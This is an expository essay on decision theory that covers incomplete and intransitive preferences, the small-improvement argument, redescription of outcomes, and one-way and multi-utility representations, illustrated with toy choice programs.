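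Nishimura and Ok propose describing an agent with two relations instead of one. The first contains the rankings the agent finds easy, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains the choices an observer sees the agent make from pairs, including the hard ones, and it is complete but may be cyclic. The observed choices must agree with the easy rankings. Also, if the agent chooses X over Y and easily ranks Y at least as high as Z, it must choose X over Z. The same holds if it easily ranks X at least as high as Y and chooses Y over Z.

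This further condition rules out the cycle in the table. The program surely prefers A+ to A and chooses A over B, so it should be willing to choose A+ over B. Picking B instead would ignore an easy comparison that bears on the hard one. But the condition doesn't rule out cycles among options that are *all* hard to compare. Nishimura and Ok give the example of a group whose easy rankings are the unanimous ones and which otherwise decides by majority vote. The three voters from the previous section are such a group. They don't all agree on any pair from A, B and C, so every pair is hard to compare, and their majority choices form a cycle.

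Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) connects the two failures. A person's judgments about what is better for her may be transitive but incomplete, and the choices she makes when those judgments don't rank her options may be intransitive. According to Mandler's *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), which axiom she violates depends on whether we define her preferences as her welfare judgments, which can be incomplete, or as her choices, which can be intransitive. Either way, she can avoid making herself worse off by keeping what she has unless someone offers her something unambiguously better.

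So a cycle in forced answers is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Letting the agent decline to choose helps distinguish cyclic preferences from missing ones. An agent with cyclic preferences would still pick A over B, B over C and C over A, while an agent with missing preferences would answer fewer questions and might show no cycle.

### Early doubts about completeness

Economists had doubts about completeness from the beginning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes this axiom is "appropriate or even convenient". Robert Aumann published the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). Aumann thought that all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found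 only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

People may well violate independence or transitivity, but one can still argue that they shouldn't. Aumann saw no such argument for completeness. McCarthy and colleagues think it is beyond dispute that allowing for incomplete preferences is important. But in the same year, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) claimed in *Consequences of comparability* that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences. They mainly target the argument that has done most to convince philosophers that preferences can be incomplete.

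### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa introduced this argument in 1974 as an objection to completeness. In a well-known version, which Ruth Chang based on work by Joseph Raz, someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer. Neither seems better than the other. Raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars makes that career slightly better than it was, but it doesn't seem to make it better than the legal career. Dorr and colleagues set out the premises as follows, with x for the clarinet career, x+ for the same career with the raise, and y for the legal one:

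1. x is not better than y, and y is not better than x.
2. x+ is better than x.
3. x+ is not better than y.

The conclusion is that neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. The argument is valid if "at least as good as" is transitive. If x and y were comparable, they would be equally good by premise 1. By premise 2, x+ is better than x, so it would also be better than y, which contradicts premise 3.

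For the cautious program, the corresponding premises are its three outputs, which we can check by running it. For people and values, the premises need support. The usual argument for premise 1 is that the options differ in several respects and there is no privileged way to weigh those respects. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which is worse. The same reasoning supports premise 3, since an extra ten dollars doesn't settle how to weigh music against law.

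Someone can refuse to trade one value against another without having a gap in their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses James Griffin's notion of trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Someone with such values will never accept less of the greater value in exchange for more of the lesser, but can still rank every pair of options, like the cinema visitor who always put the row before the column.

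#### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the conclusion as it stands. Neither career is better and they are not equally good, so they are incomparable.

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds between the careers, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. In her argument, Mozart is clearly more creative than a certain very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leads from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small improvement in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must compare in some other way.

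The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. A defender of incomparability can therefore resist the argument by denying that small steps are always harmless.

The disagreement between Raz and Chang makes little difference for utility functions. If two options are on a par and neither is at least as good as the other, parity violates completeness just as a gap does. If we count each as at least as good as the other, we are again recording a tie, and transitivity fails.

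#### Vagueness

Perhaps the premises only seem true because "better" is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which someone stops being bald, and likewise there may be no exact salary at which the clarinet career becomes better than the legal one. For salaries near the boundary, "the clarinet career is better" would be neither clearly true nor clearly false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't establish strict incomparability because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

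John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose we gradually raise the clarinettist's salary from a level where the legal career is clearly better to one where the clarinet career is clearly better. If the careers are incomparable somewhere in between, we would expect the upper edge of that range to be vague. At that edge, it is false that the legal career is better, but not clearly false that the clarinet career is better. Under what Broome calls the collapsing principle, this makes the clarinet career better, so the edge can't be vague after all. But "better" clearly has vague edges, so Broome concludes that the range in the middle contains vagueness rather than incomparability.

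Dorr and colleagues sympathise with the conclusion but offer a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is now indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. Let b be the original bronze and b+ that bronze plus the crown. The statue isn't lighter than b, and it isn't clearly false that the statue is heavier than b. By the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier than b. By the same reasoning, b+ is heavier than the statue. The statue's weight would then lie strictly between the two, as if it included only part of the crown, which is certainly wrong.

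One response to the worry about vagueness is to use a larger improvement. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses such variations and finds them at least initially more promising. For example, a rent cut of 180 is hardly a small improvement, but it still doesn't make the cautious program choose A over B. The program isn't vague either, because its rule determines an exact output for every pair of flats. So gaps don't have to come from vagueness, even if many of our own do.

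#### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend the principle that any two things that have some degree of a quality are comparable in that quality. Part of their evidence is that we readily infer "Kyle's paper is better" from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". If the papers could be incomparable, this inference would be invalid, because Taylor's paper could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better.

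They also argue that incomparability has absurd consequences. Suppose that if one career is good and another isn't, then the first is better, a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. Two incomparable careers must then be either both good or both not good. Now consider a long series of clarinet careers, from terrible to excellent, in which each pays ten dollars more than the last. By the reasoning behind the small-improvement argument, for any two neighbours in the series, some legal career is incomparable with both. So the neighbours must also be either both good or both not good. Applying this to each pair of neighbours in turn, either all of the careers are good or none of them is.

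A defender of incomparability could say that no legal career is incomparable with both a good clarinet career and one that is not good. Dorr and colleagues reply that stopping incomparability at this boundary looks arbitrary, because weighing music against law is no easier there than anywhere else. The same reasoning would require further boundaries for "very good" and "extremely good". The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Risberg and Carlsson reply to the arguments that start from this principle in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024), and maintain that incomparability is possible.

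To get from values to preferences, Dorr and colleagues treat preferring tea to coffee as the same thing as liking tea more. If any two degrees of liking are comparable, everyone who has preferences about both drinks prefers one or is indifferent. They think people who report gaps in their preferences have mistaken not knowing what they prefer for having no preference. The argument also rules out circular preferences, because "likes more than" is transitive. On their view, neither program has the preferences its outputs suggest.

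Dorr and colleagues accept that their conclusion conflicts with defining preference as a disposition to choose, a view they attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone can be disposed to choose x+ over x but not disposed to choose anything from x and y or from x+ and y. Suppose that being indifferent between x and y means having the same preferences about each in relation to everything else. Then, on Savage's definition, this person neither prefers one of x and y to the other nor is indifferent between them, so they have a gap. Dorr and colleagues reject the definition on the grounds that philosophers of mind gave up defining mental states by behaviour decades ago.

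That may be right about what we ordinarily mean by "prefer", but here the relation ≽ records what an algorithm returns. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can stipulate comparative relations that break their principle. Their example is logicians who call one claim "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. The cautious program's rule defines a relation of the same kind. No assignment of numbers to A, A+ and B reproduces its three outputs, whatever we decide about clarinettists and lawyers.

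## Redescribing the options so that a utility function exists

Some people object that the circular program does have a utility function, which we can construct from its answers. This function assigns a number to each combination of a menu and a choice from it, not to A, B and C themselves.

| Menu | Choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 |
| A and B | B | 0 |
| B and C | B | 1 |
| B and C | C | 0 |
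| C and A | C | 1 |
| C and A | A | 0 |

Anything else the program might do gets 0. Whichever pair we offer, one choice is worth 1 and the other 0, and the program always makes the choice with the higher number.

The arithmetic is correct. The proof that no utility function represents the cyclic preferences assumes that B has a single utility, which must be lower than A's and higher than C's. In the table, B has utility 0 when paired with A and 1 when paired with C, so the inequalities no longer form a chain.

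### Every algorithm maximises something

The same trick works for any algorithm. Let f(M) be what the algorithm returns from menu M, and let U(M, X) be 1 if X = f(M) and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then maximises U on every menu. The proof doesn't assume completeness or transitivity, and it works for any number of options or menus.

It also covers the cautious program from the previous section, if we count "neither" as a possible output. We assign 1 to returning "neither" from A and B, "neither" from A+ and B, and A+ from A+ and A. If an algorithm returns different options on different occasions, we can assign 1 to each of them, although the function then doesn't represent how often the algorithm returns each one.

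A more economical version splits only some of the options. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, replaces A with two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The circle then becomes a ranking of four options:

A when the alternative is B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A when the alternative is C

The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. We could equally have split B or C, and the program's answers give no reason to choose one over another. If every menu is a pair, splitting all but two of the options is always enough, however many there are. Each version of a split option appears in only one comparison, so it can't be part of a cycle, and two unsplit options can't form a cycle on their own.

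### What the new function can't do

An ordinary utility function can represent only six of the eight possible patterns of strict pairwise answers over three options, but a function that depends on both the menu and the choice can represent all eight, as well as every pattern over a larger set. Saying that a program maximises such a function therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of answers.

It also predicts nothing about a new menu. Suppose a program returns A from A and B, and B from B and C. If an ordinary utility function represents its choices, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C), so we can predict that the program will return A from A and C, and also from all three. The values of U for the first two menus imply nothing about these choices. We have to see what the program returns and then assign values of U to match.

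An ordinary utility function for ten options consists of ten numbers. If the program never ties, a good sorting method can recover its ranking from at most 22 questions about pairs, and the ranking then predicts the answers for the rest of the 45 pairs, of which there are at least 23. A function of menu and choice needs 90 numbers for the pairs alone and 5,110 for all menus of two or more options, and under it the answer for one menu doesn't help to predict the answer for any other.

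U is in effect a separate ranking for each menu, written as if it were a single scale, so its numbers aren't comparable across menus. We could add 100 to the numbers for A and B in the menu {A, B} without changing any choice. With an ordinary utility function, adding 100 to u(A) and u(B) might change the choice between B and C.

This dispute is partly about words. The original claim is that no function of A, B and C alone represents the circle, and a function of something else isn't a counterexample to that. Someone can still call U a utility function, and a model of human choice may well need to include the menu, since people's choices often depend on it.

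Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the same construction to criticise the argument that highly capable AI systems must be goal-directed because they will look to us like expected utility maximisers. He replaces the menu with the whole history of what a system has observed and done, then assigns 1 to the action the system takes after that history and 0 to every other action. Any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, maximises a function built this way, so the existence of a utility function over histories implies little about a system's goals. (Shah does expect goal-directed behaviour from most systems that explicitly represent and maximise a utility function, because that function would have to be fairly simple.) The research group AI Impacts compares the twitching robot to an airline passenger who has paid for a journey and isn't worried by the suggestion that the airline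 exploited her. The robot, too, might care about whole histories rather than a sum of separate successes.

### When the menu changes the option

Sometimes a finer description of the options is a better one. Suppose someone drives from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Oakland, and then back to San Jose. She may just enjoy a change, so the trip doesn't show that she has circular preferences among the three cities. Each time, she chooses where to go next given where she has been, and an ordinary utility function can represent a taste for variety. Such a taste can't explain the circular program's choices, because someone resets the program before every question.

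Filipović uses an example from John Broome in which a man's preferences form a circle but make sense. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay there. Turning them down for Rome doesn't seem cowardly to him, because he sees visiting Rome as cultured.

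Staying at home is cowardly only if mountaineering was on offer, so Maurice seems to have four possible outcomes, not three:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| home, without being a coward | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| mountaineering | 1 |
| home, as a coward | 0 |

We can use these utilities to predict choices that Maurice's answers don't cover. If he has all three options, staying at home is cowardly and worth 0, so he should choose Rome. If we replace mountaineering with something else that frightens him, such as white-water rafting, staying at home should again be a poor choice. These predictions could be wrong, so the description has content that the table of ones and zeros lacks.

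Good manners can also make preferences circular. Suppose a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit, and the guest takes one and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered a big apple and a small one, the guest takes the small one, because taking the bigger one seems greedy. The circle again disappears if we distinguish taking the big apple greedily from taking it politely.

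Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, uses cases where choices depend on the menu to argue that we can't determine whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss one of his examples, in which a person has first pick of some pieces of cake. Call the pieces x, y and z, from smallest to largest. She takes y when all three are available, but x when only x and y are, because she politely avoids the largest piece. No utility function over x, y and z fits both choices, since the first requires u(y) > u(x) and the second u(x) > u(y).

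Her choices violate the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. One way to rescue the property is to include what she leaves for the other person in the description of each option. Then "x for her and y for the other" is an option on the small menu, and "x for her and y or z for the other" is an option on the large one. The two menus now have no options in common, so the contraction property holds only because it never applies. Baccelli and Mongin call this kind of rescue vacuous. Attaching a menu to every option in the circular program is vacuous too, because transitivity applies only when the same option appears in two comparisons, and now none does.

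Baccelli and Mongin also consider a second description vacuous, one that labels each piece by its rank in size. That seems too harsh, because the contraction property does apply under this description. The small menu contains the largest and second-largest pieces, which are both on the large menu too, and she satisfies the property by taking the second-largest piece from each menu. The description also predicts that she will take the second-largest of four pieces.

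In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The menu matters because she learns something about the acquaintance from it. She would presumably also decline if a neighbour had told her about the cocaine. We can therefore treat tea with a cocaine user and tea with someone who seems harmless as different options, without mentioning the menu.

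These cases are easy because we know what the people care about. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík observes that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill.

### Rules for telling options apart

Filipović gives an example where a finer description seems illegitimate. Herb wants to invest in shares solely to get a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", just as we split Maurice's option of staying at home. But the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares Herb could have bought. We need some way to allow the redescription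 for Maurice but not for Herb.

Broome's principle is that two outcomes should count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home is cowardly when mountaineering is on offer, that makes it a worse outcome, so Maurice has a justifier. Herb has none, given his aim. In Broome's other formulation, rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. We can then describe Herb's options as finely as we like, but he must rank both versions of "Fiat" equally, so his preferences form a cycle again.

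Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*, on which we should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting either one for certain. For most purposes this agrees with Broome's principle. The two differ when rationality forbids preferring either outcome but permits a preferential gap between them. Gustafsson's rule then counts the outcomes as different, because indifference is not the only rational attitude, while Broome's counts them as the same.

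Gustafsson's treatment of Maurice's example shows why the choice of description matters. "Home when the only alternative is Rome" and "home when the only alternative is mountaineering" differ both in the alternative and in whether staying at home is cowardly. He thinks it is rational to care about the cowardice but not about the alternative as such, so he treats the first outcome as the same as "home, without being a coward".

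This makes Maurice's preferences easier to test. Nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "home when the only alternative is Rome", because mountaineering would then be an alternative. Philosophers call a preference between two such outcomes non-practical. But someone could offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. For example, he might have a broken ankle that gives him a perfectly good excuse. If he still chose mountaineering, cowardice would not explain his circle, and the cycle would return:

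home, without being a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, without being a coward

A description that mentions cowardice can therefore fail a test that a description that mentions only the menu can never face.

Gustafsson also considers an objection based on the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump. Rationality arguably requires this drinker to be indifferent between the one-lump and two-lump cups, and between the two-lump and three-lump cups. The rule would then treat the first cup as the same as the second, and the second as the same as the third. But it would treat the first and third as different, because it is rational to prefer the third to the first. This contradicts the transitivity of identity.

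He replies that the drinker can tell the first two cups apart indirectly. The one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup, and the two-lump cup doesn't. This is a noticeable difference between the first two cups, so rationality doesn't require indifference. The reply saves the rule but makes it more permissive, since a difference in how two options compare with a third can now distinguish them. Herb might say that his two versions of "Fiat" differ in much the same way. To exclude his case, we need a further judgement about which differences it is rational to care about.

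Neither rule helps with the circular program as we first described it. We know only which of A, B and C the program returns from each pair, so we have no equivalent of cowardice or greed to add. If we learned that the program chose fruit for a polite guest, we might have a good reason to split one of the options, but that reason would come from what the program is for or how it works, not from its three answers.

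### Substantive judgements in a formal theory

Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational in itself. On this view, rationality rules out only certain combinations of preferences, specified by axioms such as transitivity. Broome's principle conflicts with this view because it requires us to judge that a preference between two particular outcomes would be irrational, whatever else the agent prefers. Broome accepts this and takes it as an argument against the Humean view. He argues that transitivity is an empty requirement without some limit on redescription, and that any adequate limit will include judgements that a Humean can't make.

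Filipović objects that it is hard to say what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice has a different reason for choosing mountaineering over home. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after turning down the real thing. This feeling is a justifier if it makes staying at home a worse outcome. But to decide whether it does, we first need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to let his feelings about a rejected alternative affect how he ranks what he gets, which is the question the principle was supposed to answer. If we count the feeling, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen shouldn't count too.

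One reply is that the judgements belong to the description of the problem, not to the axioms. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. On this definition, we have to decide what the agent cares about before applying transitivity, just as we have to decide what to measure before doing arithmetic. This is reasonable if there is evidence about what the agent cares about apart from the choices in question. Without such evidence, we could say that Herb cares about which shares he turned down, and transitivity would again rule nothing out.

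Gustafsson replies that we need some restriction on redescription, because without one every requirement of rationality is compatible with every sequence of choices. He gives the same answer to people who use redescription to defend circular preferences against money pumps. This seems right, but it shows only that we need some restriction, not that Broome's or Gustafsson's is the right one.

Filipović also discusses a proposal by James Dreier, which relies on non-practical preferences instead of a judgement about what is rational. We would ask Maurice whether he prefers "home when the only alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. If he does, the distinction is his and not one we added to make his preferences look consistent. This is more acceptable to a Humean, but no choice could reveal the preference, so we have to rely on what Maurice tells us.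 A program that only picks from menus can't provide such evidence.

Filipović rejects the proposed limits and would rather give up finer descriptions altogether. On this view, Maurice's preferences are rational even though they are intransitive, because rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. It would require it of Herb's investments but not of Maurice's holidays. The axiom keeps its force where it applies, but we would then need to say which domains those are, and that seems no easier than saying which differences between outcomes matter.

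Baccelli and Mongin instead object that applying a rule like Broome's tests a redescription as it stands without making it more informative. Even a well-justified redescription may preserve an axiom only by leaving it with nothing to apply to. They recommend developing each redescription with the ordinary tools of decision theory to see whether it supports further conclusions. For Sen's examples, they find that even then the consistency conditions hold only trivially. They conclude that redescription can't settle whether to defend an axiom or the preferences that violate it.

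## What remains when only completeness fails

If we record the cautious program's refusals to choose between B and either version of A as gaps in its preferences, those preferences are transitive and only completeness fails. No utility function represents them, but a single function can still describe the preferences the program does have, and several functions together can also describe the gaps.

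### One number for each option

A one-way utility only has to preserve the preferences and ties that an agent has. The program's only preference between different options is A+ ≻ A, so the only requirement is u(A+) > u(A). If we set u(A+) = 1 and u(A) = 0, u(B) can be any number, such as 2, 1, 1/2, 0 or −1.

Gorno and Monteiro trace such functions to Aumann's 1962 work on lotteries, Marcel Richter's 1966 theory of rational choice, and Bezalel Peleg's 1970 paper on strict preferences that are transitive but may be incomplete.

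The price is that we can't read the preferences back from the numbers.

| Numbers | Possible relations between X and Y |
|---|---|
| u(X) = u(Y) | indifference, or a gap |
| u(X) > u(Y) | X ≻ Y, or a gap |

If B gets 0, it looks tied with A. If it gets 1/2, it looks better than A and worse than A+. The program doesn't rank B in any of these ways. Andrikopoulos (2020), in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, notes that u(X) ≥ u(Y) implies only that the agent doesn't prefer Y to X.

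### When a one-way utility exists

Any cycle with a strict step rules out a one-way utility. Gorno and Monteiro prove that on a finite or countable set nothing else does, so a one-way utility exists exactly when the relation is strongly acyclic. Their proof turns the relation into a complete and transitive one without losing any strict preference.

First, we add every weak preference that a chain implies, as in the test for weak cycles, and count each option as weakly preferred to itself. The resulting relation is transitive, and strong acyclicity ensures that every strict preference stays strict.

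Next, we fill the gaps. If there is a gap between X and Y, we put X above Y and add whatever follows by transitivity, so that Z ≽ W now holds whenever Z ≽ X and Y ≽ W held before. This can't contradict an earlier preference W ≻ Z. If it did, we would already have had Y ≽ W ≽ Z ≽ X, and so Y ≽ X, which means there was no gap between X and Y. On a finite set, we repeat this until no gaps remain. For infinite sets, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that a suitable completion exists.

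The completed relation has a utility function, because it is complete and transitive and the set is countable. That function respects every preference and every tie in the original relation, so it is a one-way utility for it. (Kotaro Suzumura had already shown in 1976 that the strongly acyclic relations are exactly those with such a completion.)

We can also construct the utility function directly, without the second step. On a finite set, the counting method we used for the rent program still works, because if X ≻ Y, X's count includes everything in Y's count, plus X itself. On an infinite list, the counts may be infinite, so we give the n-th option a weight of 1/2ⁿ and add the weights instead of counting options.

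Counting gives A+ the number 2, and A and B the number 1. If we add a flat C that is worse than B but not comparable with A or A+, B's number rises to 2. B now ranks above A and ties with A+, although nothing about these three flats has changed. B's position in the ranking depends on the method and the other options, not on how the program compares B with A.

### Uncountable sets

For larger sets, strong acyclicity doesn't guarantee a one-way utility. Lexicographic preferences on the square are complete and transitive, but they have no ordinary utility. They therefore have no one-way utility either, because the two are the same for a complete relation.

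For transitive relations, the extra condition has a fairly simple form, which Gorno and Monteiro credit to earlier work by Gerhard Herden and others. A set of options is *increasing* if it contains every option at least as preferred as one of its members. The condition requires a countable list of increasing sets such that, whenever X ≻ Y, some set on the list contains X but not Y.

Given such a list, we can define u(X) as the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the n-th set contains X. A preferred option belongs to every set that the other option belongs to and at least one more, so it gets a higher number. Conversely, we can build such a list from a one-way utility u by taking, for each rational q, the set of options with u above q. We can list these sets because there are countably many rationals, and at least one rational lies between any two different utilities, so some set contains the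 preferred option but not the other.

Gorno and Monteiro's own condition, separability, is closer to Debreu's. They sort options into disjoint groups called strata, none of which contains a strictly ranked pair. Whenever X ≻ Y, some stratum must contain an option that X is weakly preferred to, but no option that Y is strictly preferred to. For a complete relation, having countably many such strata is equivalent to Debreu's condition, since taking one option from each stratum gives the countable set he requires.

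When preferences have gaps, the set may not contain enough options to form the strata, even if a one-way utility exists. Separability therefore requires only that we could add options to the set, keep the relation transitive, and find countably many strata in the enlarged relation. For an arbitrary relation, the full theorem requires strong acyclicity, plus separability of the relation we get by adding every preference that a chain of preferences implies.

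A problem in welfare economics shows how a relation with many gaps can fail this condition. An infinite sequence of numbers from 0 to 1 represents the welfare of each generation. Suppose that raising one generation's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes a sequence better, and that swapping finitely many generations makes no difference. These two principles leave many pairs of sequences unranked. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function assigns a number to each sequence in a way that respects both principles. Gorno and Monteiro show that such a function would be precisely a one-way utility for the ranking that the principles generate. Total welfare is such a function when the number of generations is finite. Complete rankings that respect both principles still exist for infinitely many generations, but none has a utility function.

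### Using several functions

No single one-way utility shows which pairs the cautious program leaves unranked, but comparing several can. One function puts B above A+ and another puts B below A, so the pairs they order differently are exactly the ones the program doesn't rank.

A *multi-utility representation* is a set of functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set assigns X at least as high a value as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if, in addition, at least one function assigns X a higher value. The agent is indifferent if every function assigns X and Y the same value. The preference between them is missing if one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher.

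McCarthy and colleagues credit the concept of multi-utility representation to a 2002 paper by the economist Efe Ok, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested assigning each option a list of numbers, and Bewley used the idea in 1986. In 2011 Özgür Evren and Ok studied when all the utility functions in such a representation can be continuous.

Every transitive relation on a finite set has a multi-utility representation, provided that each option is at least as preferred as itself. For each option Z, define a function that assigns X the number 1 if X ≽ Z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose X ≽ Y. If the function for Z assigns 1 to Y, then Y ≽ Z, so X ≽ Z by transitivity and the function assigns 1 to X too. Therefore no function assigns X a lower number than Y. Now suppose X ≽ Y fails. The function for Y assigns 1 to Y, because Y ≽ Y, but assigns 0 to X. So X ≽ Y exactly when every function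 assigns X a number at least as high as Y's.

The proof does not assume that the set of options is finite, so it also covers infinite sets if we allow a function for each option. Transitivity is essential because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z.

In the following example, the cautious program compares four flats on rent and commute.

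| Flat | Rent | Minutes to work | Function for A+ | Function for A | Function for B | Function for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 880 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 900 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 700 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 800 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program prefers A+ to A. It also prefers B to C, which is worse than B on both counts. The other four pairs are gaps, and the functions disagree about them. For example, the function for A ranks A above B, and the function for B does the reverse. Adding the four numbers in each row gives 2, 1, 2 and 1, which is the one-way utility we got by counting.

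We don't need all four functions. Two functions, minus the rent and minus the minutes, also represent these preferences. A single function couldn't, because it would rank every pair of options. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) explains that the minimum number of functions is related to what mathematicians call the dimension of an order.

Some relations need more than two functions. Suppose that flats can have a garden, a lift and a balcony, and a program prefers one flat to another only if the first has all the second's features and at least one more. The program does not rank the flat with only a garden against the flat with only a lift and a balcony, so some function must rank the garden flat higher. Similarly, some function must rank the flat with only a lift above the one with a garden and a balcony, and some function must rank the flat with only a balcony above the one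 with a garden and a lift.

With only two functions, one of them would have to produce two of these rankings, say the first two. It would rank garden above lift-and-balcony, and lift-and-balcony at least as high as lift. It would also rank lift above garden-and-balcony, and garden-and-balcony at least as high as garden. Garden would then rank above itself, which is impossible, so we need at least three functions. Three are enough, one for each feature.

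The functions sometimes correspond to real points of view that must all agree before the agent acts, as with the parent who follows the children's shared preferences. But a good representation doesn't show that the agent contains those particular points of view, because different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For the flats, we could add a third function, minus the sum of rent and minutes, without changing any preference, since a flat that is at least as good on both counts also has a sum that is no higher.

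### Choosing without a best option

An option is *best* on a menu if it is at least as preferred as everything else there, and *maximal* if nothing there is strictly preferred to it. Among A+, A and B, the cautious program has no best option, because B is not comparable with the other two, but A+ and B are both maximal. The natural replacement for "choose a best option" is "choose a maximal option", which permits A+ and B and excludes A.

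This rule permits a pattern of choices that utility maximisation can't reproduce. When A and B are the only options, it permits both. When A+ is added, it still permits B but not A. Utility maximisation permits both options in a pair only if they have equal utility, so it must permit both or neither from any larger menu that includes them.

An agent that maximises a one-way utility always chooses a maximal option, because any option preferred to its choice would have a higher utility. An ordinary optimisation program can therefore use a one-way utility and never return a flat when a clearly better one is available. But the program acts on a ranking that the original agent didn't have. If u(A+) = 1, u(B) = 1/2 and u(A) = 0, it always takes A+ over B and B over A.

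We shouldn't infer from a single choice that an agent prefers one option to another. In a discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a defender of incomplete preferences considers an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B. This choice doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if we offered the same menu again.

Maximising one function from a multi-utility representation can lead us to choose a worse option when there are ties. If we look only at commutes, A+ and A are tied for first, so we might choose A even though A+ is cheaper. We can avoid this by giving the other criterion a small weight, for example by adding a hundredth of the rent to the minutes. With a similar change to the rent function, both functions become one-way utilities, and together they still represent the program's preferences among the four flats.

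D. J. White showed in 1980 that if a relation is transitive and has a one-way utility, then every maximal option maximises some one-way utility. Gorno and Monteiro strengthen this result by showing that, for any menu, there is a single one-way utility whose maximisers are exactly the maximal options on that menu. For the menu of A+, A and B, the utilities 1, 0 and 1 work.

However, the function has to depend on the menu. A single function that permitted either option in a choice between A+ and B, and either in a choice between A and B, would lead to the same contradiction as the sweetening argument.

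The form of the function also matters, because weighted sums can miss a maximal flat. Suppose D is a flat that costs 850 and is 35 minutes from work, and the menu is A, B and D. D is maximal because it is cheaper than A and closer than B. But A and B have an average rent of 800 and an average commute of 32.5 minutes, both better than D's, so at least one of them beats D on any weighted sum of rent and minutes with positive weights. A different one-way utility does select D. For example, it could score each flat as minus the sum of its rent and minutes, then add 1,000 to the score of any flat at least as good as D.

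### Expected utility with gaps

For lotteries, there is a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok published it in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes the result, which applies when the prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, as does the set of all sums of money from 0 to 100. The preferences must satisfy these conditions:

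- Each lottery is at least as preferred as itself, and preferences are transitive.
- Independence, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as preferred as the corresponding lottery in another, and both sequences converge, then the same is true of their limits.

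(Here a sequence of lotteries converges if the expected value of every continuous function of the prizes converges.) These conditions hold exactly when there is a set of continuous utility functions on the prizes such that L ≽ M if and only if every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M.

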